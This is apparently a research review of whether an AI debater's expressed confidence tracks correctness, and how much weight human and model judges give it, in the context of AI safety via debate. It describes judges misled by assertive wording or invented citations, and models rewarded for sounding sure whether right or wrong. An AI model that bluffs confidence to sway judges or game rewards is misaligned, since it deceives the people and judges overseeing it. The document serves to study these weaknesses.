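P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

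Probability theorists say that the argument "screens off" the expert's opinion. Experts form their opinions from evidence, so someone who has all of that evidence learns nothing more from the opinion. The same is true of expressed confidence, because a debater's credence also comes from evidence.

The equation holds only for a listener who knows the whole argument and can follow it. Yudkowsky adds that reliance on authority never disappears in practice, because a good authority is more likely to know of unmentioned counterevidence. One commenter objected that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. This is normal in a debate where only the debaters have read the document, so λ will usually be lower than the marginal figure but above zero.

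An example shows what goes wrong when an evaluator confuses the two. Suppose 80% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones rest on a clear quotation from the lease. Debaters sound confident on 90% of claims that have a quotation and 30% of claims that don't, whether or not the claim is right. They therefore sound confident on 78% of right claims and 42% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.86. A judge who can't look for quotations should use that ratio.

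A judge who can look for quotations should use a ratio of 1 for confidence. If right and wrong claims are equally common, a claim with a quotation is right 80% of the time, however confident it sounds. A judge who also multiplies the odds by 1.86 for confidence counts the quotation twice and gets 88%. The worked example with a ratio of 4 avoided this problem because it assumed that confidence was independent of how the content looked. In real debates, an evaluator has to estimate λ from gold labels in a regression that also includes the judge's content assessment.

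The judge's weight needs the same care. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes six model judges that scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, and each judge's median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. The judges were rewarding coverage, since longer answers to a given question covered more of the criteria. Across questions, three sets of answers averaging about 230 characters scored 0.875, and three sets averaging about 520 characters scored 0.868. Subtracting credit for length because of the within-question correlation would have removed credit for completeness. The comparison between writers is rough, since the six sets of answers can differ in other ways.

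Sometimes the data can't separate a cue from the content. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), the researchers built quality levels into the outputs, and the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of pairs. Human judges picked the better one in 66.9%. Always choosing the longer output, regardless of content, would have been far more accurate, so a full length adjustment would have discarded an almost perfect cue. Length was a cue only because of how the researchers made the outputs, so there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. With so few exceptions, a regression on these pairs could reveal little about the value of length once quality is known. The researchers regenerated outputs to reverse the length difference and had annotators judge the pairs again, but they caution that rewriting to a word count may also change quality.

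When the content is enough to decide the question, w also matters little. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 language models on invented scenarios in which two sources disagree. The models differed widely in how much they relied on a source's track record, the timing of events and the order of presentation, but once a trusted record established the facts, most chose correctly about 97–100% of the time.

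### Cue validity and cue utilisation

Psychologists have compared weights like λ and w since the 1950s, using Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model, a judge infers something they can't observe, such as tomorrow's weather, from imperfect cues, such as today's temperature. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that each cue has an ecological validity, or cue validity, which is how strongly it is associated with the truth, and a cue utilisation, which is how strongly it is associated with the judgment. The judge's achievement is how closely the judgment matches the truth.

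In an early application from 1955, Kenneth Hammond asked ten clinical psychologists to estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots. The estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. Hammond could then compare how each feature related to the test scores with how it related to the psychologists' estimates.

For debates, the truth is which debater is right and expressed confidence is one of the cues. λ belongs to the validity side and w to the utilisation side. Both are conditional weights, while lens-model studies often report simple correlations between a single cue and the truth or the judgment. The difference matters because cues usually overlap, as confidence and good content do. A regression handles the overlap by fitting all the cues together. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the standard form,

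J = β₀ + Σ βᵢCᵢ,

where J is the judgment, each Cᵢ is a cue and each βᵢ is its weight. Fitting the same cues to the truth gives a second set of weights, and the differences show which cues the judge overrates or underrates. Full adjustment sets one of the judge's weights to zero without looking at the second set.

A cue's validity is usually unknown, but Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used a cue whose correct weight can be calculated. Language models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts were AI-written, and others stated 80%. Going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Models with only pretraining shifted by less than this, and most of the versions trained further as assistants shifted by more. The study tested a stated base rate rather than expressed confidence,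 but it shows that w can be too low as well as too high, and that it can change with training.

A model can identify a valid cue without using it. Zhang and colleagues asked each model which of two conflicting sources had the better record, then swapped the records to see whether the model's choice changed. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both identified the better source at least 99% of the time, but the swap moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points and Qwen's by zero. To find w, an evaluator therefore has to vary the expressed confidence and measure how the verdict changes, rather than ask the judge about confident speakers.

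### Estimates from real systems

Measuring the lost evidence directly would require verdicts, confidence scores and gold labels for the same debates. Chat leaderboards offer a rougher test, because an adjustment that discards real quality should make a ranking agree less with independent measures of ability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, ran this test on Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. Using 127,092 votes on 116 models, they compared the raw ranking with one adjusted for formatting and another adjusted for formatting, length and language.

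Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's rank correlation with all seven capability benchmarks they used. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after formatting adjustment and 0.635 after the fuller adjustment, which also did worse than the raw ranking on five of the other six benchmarks. These drops would be expected if the adjustments discarded evidence of quality. But the confidence interval for every formatting comparison includes zero, some benchmarks had only 10 matching models, and the seven results aren't independent because they reuse the same rankings. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from the data which ranking is better, and recommend publishing both. Neither adjustment included expressed confidence.

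In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote decides the final answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier mathematical model in which agents give every answer equal weight. In that model, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, so discussion doesn't help on average. The paper proves that this expected belief rises if agents weight answers by confidence and more confident answers are more often right.

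In the worked example, which uses invented percentages, 60% of a large group answers correctly, and members sound confident on 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Counting only the confident answers raises the correct side's share of the vote from 60% to 71% (48 of every 68 votes).

The gain in experiments was smaller. Zhu and colleagues trained one set of agents to state calibrated confidence and use it, and another set only to combine answers. Both sets began their debates from deliberately varied answers. The agents trained to use confidence scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of about 2 percentage points for a Qwen model and 1.3 for a Llama model. The proof assumes that confidence correlates with correctness, but language models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so the researchers had to train the agents to meet this assumption.

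## Does expressed confidence track correctness in AI arguments?

Expressed confidence usually tracks correctness, but how closely depends on the model, the questions and whether the confidence is given as a number or in words. The link can be weak in debates, and in one experiment the more confident debater was usually wrong. There is the least evidence about the standard safety setup, where the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend.

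### What the scores measure

Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A model can improve a lot on one of these measures and hardly at all on the other.

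Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models trivia questions and had them place their confidence in one of ten bands. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, used just two high bands for more than 80% of its answers. A related model that reasons at length before answering spread its ratings more widely, and they were much closer to its real accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.042 compared with 0.129 for the chat model. But its ratings were only slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.782 compared with 0.769), so a judge could learn little more from them about which answers to trust.

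AUROC can be converted into the weight a judge should give to confidence if confidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and the debaters' scores are otherwise unrelated. With an AUROC of 0.61, a confidence gap of one standard deviation then adds about 0.4 to the log-odds that the more confident debater is right, which raises a 50% chance to 60%. With an AUROC of 0.85, the same gap adds about 1.5, which raises a 50% chance to 81%. Published results cover roughly this range of AUROCs, and some fall below it.

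### Stated confidence on single questions

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to "slow thinking", in which a model tries alternatives and backtracks, because calibration fell when they removed those steps.

The type of question mattered at least as much as the type of model. On trivia, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a hard multiple-choice test, no model got above 0.60 and some were close to chance (0.5). Part of even that weak signal came from the test format. Some ordinary models gave 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one. A debater in an open-ended argument would have no list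 of options to check an answer against.

These were open models with about 32 billion parameters, now more than a year old. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports results for four newer models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 in one set of results, but between 0.62 and 0.75 in two others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest calibration error of the four in all three sets. In one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash had about twice Claude's calibration error (0.159 against 0.075) but a higher AUROC (0.748 against 0.670). Gemini's stated confidence would therefore have been more useful to a judge choosing which of a model's answers to trust.

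ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always saying 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, which put nearly all its answers either near 25% or above 80%.

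The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a strong model's score overstates how well its confidence tracks correctness. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model could improve its score by recognising those questions and reporting 25% confidence, without being any better at judging its answers to the rest.

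Expressed confidence can't help a judge pick out mistakes if it is the same for right and wrong answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked flagship models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents to search, the models got between 82.9% and 89.4% of their answers right, but Sánchez describes them as stating the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. This was a small test by one author at a company, and his own audit found that several of the paper's conclusions were sensitive to how he graded the answers.

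Sánchez's separate chart-reading quiz illustrates a problem with comparing confidence across models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8 in confidence and got 84.3% right, while Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 89.3 and got 97.1% right. If these two disagreed about a chart, a judge who sided with the higher confidence would tend to side with the less accurate model, even if each model's confidence were a good guide to its own answers.

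### Confidence in words

Numbers are easy to score, but debaters mostly express confidence through wording. An early attempt to measure this was Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained its answer and gave a certainty score. A fine-tuned GPT-4o then rated how assertive each explanation sounded, as did 467 people in a survey. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the human ones, but only 0.064 with the certainty scores. (The paper's table gives slightly different figures, 0.593 and 0.054.)

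The 0.064 correlation understates the link between assertive wording and the certainty score, because the survey included altered explanations. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation once to sound more assertive and once to sound less so, which changed the wording but not the score. The correlation was 0.14 among the survey's original explanations and 0.3 in the main analysis of unaltered explanations. The certainty score, which Ghafouri and colleagues call "internal", is a number the model stated when asked and the researchers then recalibrated. The study mainly shows that a model's wording and its stated number can disagree, and it doesn't measure how often the assertive explanations were right.

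Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, compared wording with correctness in 3,000 arguments written by GPT-5.5 Chat. An automatic measure of hedging had a correlation of −0.03 with correctness and −0.01 with stated numerical confidence, neither statistically significant. Coherence correlated more strongly with correctness, at +0.19. If hedging is this uninformative in general, an evaluator who subtracts its effect loses almost no evidence. But that result wouldn't justify subtracting the effect of stated numerical confidence, since hedging barely correlates with it.

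### From single answers to disagreements

Nearly all of these figures measure marginal validity, so they don't estimate λ. They will usually overstate how much information expressed confidence adds for a judge who can assess the content.

AUROC can also overstate how much confidence helps a judge in a debate, because it compares answers across different questions. Suppose two debaters both say 95% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and both are right more often on the easy ones. Confidence then predicts correctness across questions. But in each debate the two report the same confidence, so it doesn't help the judge choose between them. An evaluator needs to know how often the more confident debater is right when the two disagree.

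### When debaters choose their answers

In Ji's experiment, three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat each decided whether some evidence supported a claim. Their prompts made one a skeptic, one an advocate and one a domain expert, but each could reach either verdict. They answered separately, then read each other's arguments and answered again. Ji tested them on 1,950 examples from six benchmarks.

Confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.535 in the first round and 0.606 in the second. Second-round confidence correlated much more strongly with first-round confidence (+0.69) than with correctness (+0.10). Accuracy also didn't rise consistently with confidence. Answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, while those at 0.9 or above were right about 58% of the time. A regression that gives each unit of confidence the same weight can't represent this pattern.

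Three copies of one model reading the same evidence have little information that they don't share, so this may be an unfavourable case for testing whether confidence tracks correctness. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) describes ConfMAD, a system that pairs GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each model gives an answer, a reason and a confidence score, then they discuss the question for two rounds. If they still disagree, the system takes the more confident model's answer. The score is either a number the model states or one the system computes from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. A model can't raise the computed score just by using more confident language.

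Lin and Hooi counted how often the correct model was the more confident one when the two had different answers and different scores. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, using the computed scores:

| Confidence score | Initial answers | One round later |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 60.8% (129 of 212) | 27.3% (27 of 99) |
| Platt scaling | 66.8% (263 of 394) | 57.5% (100 of 174) |
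| Temperature scaling | 68.3% (231 of 338) | 58.5% (86 of 147) |

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities of being right, and temperature scaling makes a similar correction with a single number. As long as higher raw scores still mean higher probabilities, Platt scaling preserves the ranking of a model's own answers but changes how they compare with other models' answers, because each model's scores now reflect its own record. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 would need this correction.

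In the uncalibrated debates, the more confident model was right in 61% of the initial disagreements but wrong in 73% of those that remained a round later. Lin and Hooi don't explain the reversal, but selection may be part of it. If hesitant models that are wrong tend to yield to confident models that are right, those disagreements end, and a larger share of the remaining ones involve a confident model that is wrong and won't yield. An evaluator who estimated the weight of confidence from opening statements and applied it to later rounds could therefore treat confidence as evidence of correctness when it is evidence of error.

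Despite this, turning off calibration didn't consistently lower the whole system's accuracy. With computed scores on MMLU, the GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 pair scored 80.1% without calibration and 83.5% with Platt scaling. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the GPT-4o-mini and Llama pair scored 71.9% without it and 71.1% with it. One likely reason is that the final choice depends on confidence only when the models still disagree.

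Sharing confidence seemed to help overall. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama on MMLU, accuracy rose from 78.3% without confidence scores to 83.3% with Platt-scaled scores. Part of that gain could come from how the system settles disagreements, since the version without scores chose between the two answers at random. But Llama's own final answers also improved, from 76.7% to 83.4%, so the scores seem to have helped the discussion itself.

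### When the experimenter assigns the sides

Safety researchers usually assign each debater an answer, so one debater has to defend the wrong one. Suppose two copies of a model have read a lease, and both think there is a 90% chance that clause 14 allows early exit. The copy arguing for early exit has 90% credence in its own claim, and the copy arguing against it has 10%. If both reported those numbers, the judge would know which side the model believed. But if the researchers tell both copies to be as persuasive as possible, each may write "certainly" about its assigned answer, and the judge then can't infer their credences from the confidence they express.

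Expressed confidence can still be evidence of correctness when positions are assigned. If the instructions make both copies of the model sound more confident by the same amount, the difference between them remains. It disappears if both reach the top of the confidence scale, or if their wording no longer varies with the probability the model assigns to each position.

When a debater chooses its own side, the choice suggests which answer it believes, and its expressed confidence can then show how strongly it believes it. However, two copies of the same model will often choose the same side, which leaves nothing to debate. Different models disagree more often, but they may use the confidence scale differently.

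Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured how confident models are when assigned a side to argue. They ran 60 debates on policy motions among ten models, and the debaters privately estimated their chance of winning after each speech. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, although the two sides' chances should add up to 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%. When debaters faced a copy of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, and even those told that their chance was exactly 50% ended at 57.1%.

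A debater's confidence tended to rise whichever side it had, but the gap between two debaters' confidence may still be informative. If both overestimate their chances by 30 points, the overestimates cancel. The debaters also bet on whether they would win, and a debater could reasonably expect to win with a false claim. Policy motions have no gold label, and Prasad and Nguyen couldn't establish who had won because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves.

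Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that reasoning models were less overconfident, which seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' findings. The difference in tasks could explain this. Yoon's models rated answers they had chosen themselves, so thinking longer could expose a mistake and lower their confidence. A debater with a fixed side may use the extra thinking to find more reasons why it should win.

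A user's claim about whether a statement is true can also disturb a model's stated confidence, though it is much weaker pressure than an assigned side. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) gave seven models 2,000 true statements, with the user claiming to know that each statement was correct or that it was incorrect. Every model's calibration error was lowest when the user affirmed the statement and highest when the user denied it. The difference was about 15 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 68 for o3-mini.

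Assigning sides can also change the answers models give. Lin and Hooi compared ConfMAD with an earlier format in which one model must oppose the other's answer. The earlier format was less accurate than ordinary debate without confidence scores in seven of eight comparisons, and the opposing model gave wrong answers to questions it could have got right. That format also uses a moderator to pick the final answer, so the assigned opposition may not explain the whole difference.

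*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that debaters are more persuasive when they argue in line with their own beliefs. But when a model judge compared arguments on particular qualities, it more often rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. These ratings don't measure confidence, but they suggest that disbelief needn't make an argument look weaker, so a judge may not notice it.

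A direct test would run the same questions with assigned and chosen sides and check each debater's expressed confidence against gold labels. None of these studies made that comparison. Until someone does, an evaluator shouldn't apply a confidence weight from debates with chosen answers, such as ConfMAD's, to debates with assigned ones.

### The judge's own confidence

A judge's confidence in its own verdict can be informative even when the debaters' confidence isn't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned a side. The readers' verdicts were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their stated confidence was at least 75 out of 100. With a cutoff of 85, which 27.6% of the verdicts met, accuracy rose only to 75.0%.

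A judge's confidence helps an evaluator decide which verdicts to rely on, but it doesn't show whether the more confident debater was right. A judge may also be sure of a verdict because the winning debater sounded sure, so keeping only the confident verdicts could select for the debates that tone influenced most.

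## Do judges give confidence more weight than it deserves?

Several experiments show that judges respond to confident wording even when it carries no information about correctness, so the weight they give it (w) is often above zero. But no published study appears to show that w exceeds the warranted weight (λ) in debates where the arguers chose their own words, because that would require measuring both weights on the same arguments. The effect also varies a lot between judges. Adding hedges made one small model reject half of the correct answers it had accepted without them, while a much stronger recent model picked the right answer 99% of the time even when the wrong one sounded more confident.

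### Crowdworkers and assertive answers

People who check AI answers for mistakes seem to trust assertive ones too readily, much as jurors are often said to trust confident witnesses. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for errors in answers from five language models. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to write authoritatively, as if it were very knowledgeable. For others, it told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. The crowdworkers' own instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then annotated a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. These figures leave out answers in which the model refused the request:

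| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found errors in cautious answers at more than half the rate the researchers did, but in assertive answers at only about a tenth of the researchers' rate. The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, while the researchers found the most errors in them.

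The figures in the second column are less certain than those in the first. The researchers' sample seems to have included only about 50 to 60 answers per instruction, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. They also acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. If the rise is real, it may be because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

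A hidden instruction changes a model's assertiveness (A) without changing what the model knows. The experiment therefore shows that people trust confidence that came from a prompt, but it can't show how well they use confidence that reflects credence. Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers reported fewer errors in more assertive answers, whether or not the model had an instruction about tone. Without the instruction, this could be a bias or a correct inference. The researchers have the same doubt about the 0.68 correlation between how assertive an answer sounded and how highly people rated its quality, since good answers may sound more assertive.

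### Adding markers to finished answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that separates wording from content by adding epistemic markers to finished answers. The researchers started with 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions. They had GPT-4o write one version of each answer with a "strengthener", such as "I am confident that", and one with a "weakener", such as "I'm not sure". Human annotators then checked the results. Each of five judge models saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the chatbot's answer, and decided whether that version was correct.

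The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

| Judge | Plain | With strengthener | With weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Weakeners also raised the share of GPT-4's incorrect answers that Llama-3-8B rejected, from 46.8% to 87.2%. So hedging mostly made this judge less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

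Most of the judges were slightly less likely to accept answers with strengtheners. A regression with one weight for confidence doesn't fit a judge like Llama-3-8B, which accepts plain answers more often than hedged or emphatic ones. The weight would have to be positive between hedged and plain answers and negative between plain and emphatic ones.

A reference answer should settle whether a short factual answer is right. When a judge has one, λ is close to zero even if the hedging is natural, so penalizing correct answers for hedging is a mistake. However, some of the weakeners were strong, and a judge might read one like "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but…" as declining to answer.

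Human judges did much better on the same task. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged 100 answers. They agreed with the gold labels 87.3% of the time for both plain answers and answers with strengtheners, and 87.0% of the time for answers with weakeners. This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' findings, because the EMBER annotators had the reference answer in front of them, while the crowdworkers had to look the facts up and some may have relied on tone.

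Another part of EMBER is closer to a debate because the judge has no reference answer. In each of its 823 comparisons, the judge sees an instruction and two outputs, one correct and one incorrect, and chooses between them.

| Correct output | Incorrect output | Llama-3-8B chooses correctly | GPT-4o chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hedged | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 93.3% |
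| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 88.3% |

If judges penalize a hedge equally in correct and incorrect outputs, we can calculate w from the first and last rows. For the gap between a plain output and a hedged one, w is about 1.4 for Llama-3-8B and 0.6 for GPT-4o. These figures pool easy and hard comparisons, so they somewhat understate the weight in a single comparison.

Weights of this size can reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's outputs beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time when neither model hedged. With weakeners added to GPT-4o's outputs, they won only 22.8% of the time.

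### A penalty that disappeared

The way an experimenter writes the hedges can create an apparent bias. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested whether judges penalize hedging in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, again had a reference answer. In a pilot built from five questions, it accepted 19 of 20 correct assertive answers (95.0%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60.0%).

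The researchers inspected the errors and found that some of their templates, especially the Hindi ones, were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread. They rewrote the templates as simpler single sentences and added checks for problems such as duplicates and incorrect answers that contained the right one. They also expanded the test to 320 questions, with 5,120 answers, in a benchmark called PolyJudge-Uncertain. On this benchmark, the judge accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones.

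Because the researchers changed the templates and added questions at the same time, the figures don't isolate the effect of the repair. But if the judge generally penalized hedging, the penalty should have shown up in the larger benchmark too.

A preference for assertive answers did remain when the judge compared two answers. It could choose either one or call a tie.

| Pair | Chose assertive | Chose hedged | Tie |
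|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct answer, assertive wrong answer | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Datta and Baitalik conclude that this judge uses assertiveness as a tie-breaker. We can infer little about the size of w from the large effect in the first row, because when two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny positive weight can decide nearly every comparison. The last row shows that the weight was almost never large enough to overcome a factual difference the judge could check.

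The researchers tested one model with one prompt. They suggest the preference may have arisen because their reference answers were short and direct, so the assertive versions matched them more closely in form.

### Newer judges

Recent judges seem harder to mislead with tone, though few tests exist. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that many people answer wrongly. A language model rewrote the wrong answers to sound certain ("It is definitively established that…") and the right ones to sound unsure ("It is possible that…"). Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

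The paper doesn't report accuracy for the same answers in a neutral tone, so we can't tell how many of the errors were due to tone. Some probably were, because warning the judges about confident phrasing raised Gemma's accuracy to 96.4% and gpt-oss-120b's to 96.0%. Invented academic citations misled the judges much more than assertive phrasing did. When the wrong answers included such citations, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma. Strong models may also already know many of the TruthfulQA answers, and so rely little on tone.

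The weight a judge gives to confidence can depend on the judging procedure as well as the model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a "confidence attack", in which the researchers make one of two candidates more assertive. The attack shifted the probability of an outcome by about 0.04 to 0.11 under the baseline procedure, by at most 0.02 under the most resistant procedure, and by 0.08 to 0.14 under the most susceptible one. An estimate of w therefore applies to a particular combination of judge and instructions.

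*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested judges including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for nine biases, such as favouring an answer with a fake citation or an emotional tone, but did not test whether they prefer answers that express certainty.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The manipulations were anchoring, fallacies, jargon and extra length, so the study doesn't show how people respond to confidence in a debate.

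### Why randomised markers cannot reveal warrant

EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain attach different confidence markers to the same answer. This is a good way to measure w, because nothing else should change with the wording. In the causal graph, the experimenter removes the arrow from credence to expressed confidence and sets the confidence directly.

But removing that arrow also removes any evidence the wording carried. Within each benchmark, a hedged answer is as likely to be right as a plain one, so λ is zero by design and any use of the marker counts as an error. The same reasoning is common in research on other biases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) changes features such as citations, length and emotional tone while preserving an answer's factual content, and treats any resulting change in score as bias. That is fair for the altered answers, but the same response isn't necessarily a mistake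 in natural text, where the feature may be correlated with correctness.

A judge that uses confidence perfectly could fail such a test. In the earlier worked example, the best judge multiplies the odds by 4 when only one side sounds confident. When the content favours one side by 3 to 1, this judge is right 77.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a judge that ignores tone.

Suppose an experimenter decides each side's tone by tossing a coin. In half of the debates, only one side sounds confident. The first judge always follows that side, because a ratio of 4 outweighs a ratio of 3, and is right in half of these debates. Its overall accuracy falls to 62.5%, while the judge that ignores tone stays at 75%. If the experimenter always makes the wrong side confident and the right side hesitant, as Yin and colleagues did, the first judge gets every debate wrong. The judge that ignores tone would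 therefore score higher on both tests, even though it does worse on real debates.

These experiments can still reveal mistakes if separate evidence, such as a reference answer, suggests that λ is near zero. They also show how much a debater could gain by bluffing. But an evaluator can't use them alone to decide how much of the effect of confidence to subtract from verdicts in natural debates.

### Is a tie-breaker harmless?

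If both answers are correct, choosing the more assertive one doesn't reduce accuracy. And if two arguments look equally good but only one can be right, confidence is a sensible tie-breaker whenever λ is positive. So the preference for assertive answers in PolyJudge-Uncertain seems harmless as long as the verdicts are used only to pick answers.

Verdicts can also serve as rewards in training, where the preference for assertive answers matters even when both answers are correct. If a tie counts as half a win, the assertive version won 99.8% of the comparisons between correct answers and 53.4% of those between wrong ones. A model rewarded on these comparisons would score higher by sounding sure, whether its answer was right or wrong and whatever its credence.

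One could reply that a direct correct answer deserves a higher reward than a hedged one because it is more useful. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models (models that score answers during training), takes this view, proposing that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, and both above any incorrect answer. The reward models in the study often failed to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

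Rewarding an arguer for being sure and right encourages honesty only if being sure and wrong is penalised. The Brier score, on which lower is better, does both. A correct answer scores 0.0025 at 95% confidence and 0.16 at 60%, while a wrong answer scores 0.9025 at 95% and 0.36 at 60%. An arguer therefore does best on average by stating its true credence. The PolyJudge-Uncertain judge rewarded assertiveness in correct answers. When both answers were wrong, it usually called a tie, but when it chose one, it favoured the assertive answer by 116 to 30.

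The method in *One Bias After Another* moves reward models closer to the Brier pattern. With it applied, the models scored direct answers higher where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and uncertain answers higher where they had ranked those answers incorrectly. A tie-breaker with that pattern would give the answering model some incentive to hedge when it estimates that its answer is probably wrong.

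### The missing study

Finding out whether judges overuse confidence requires estimates of both w and λ, which so far come from separate experiments. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how informative unprompted hedging is. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was a weak guide to correctness overall (AUROC of 0.56) because most wrong answers had no hedge. But hedges were informative when they did appear, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged answers.

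Suppose one of two answers is right, only one is hedged, and each answer's hedging depends only on whether that answer is right. The odds that the unhedged answer is right are then (0.889 × 0.247) / (0.111 × 0.753), or about 2.6 to 1, which is a weight of about 0.97 in log-odds. By that standard, the weights from EMBER would mean that Llama-3-8B, at 1.4, gave hedging too much weight and GPT-4o, at 0.6, gave it too little.

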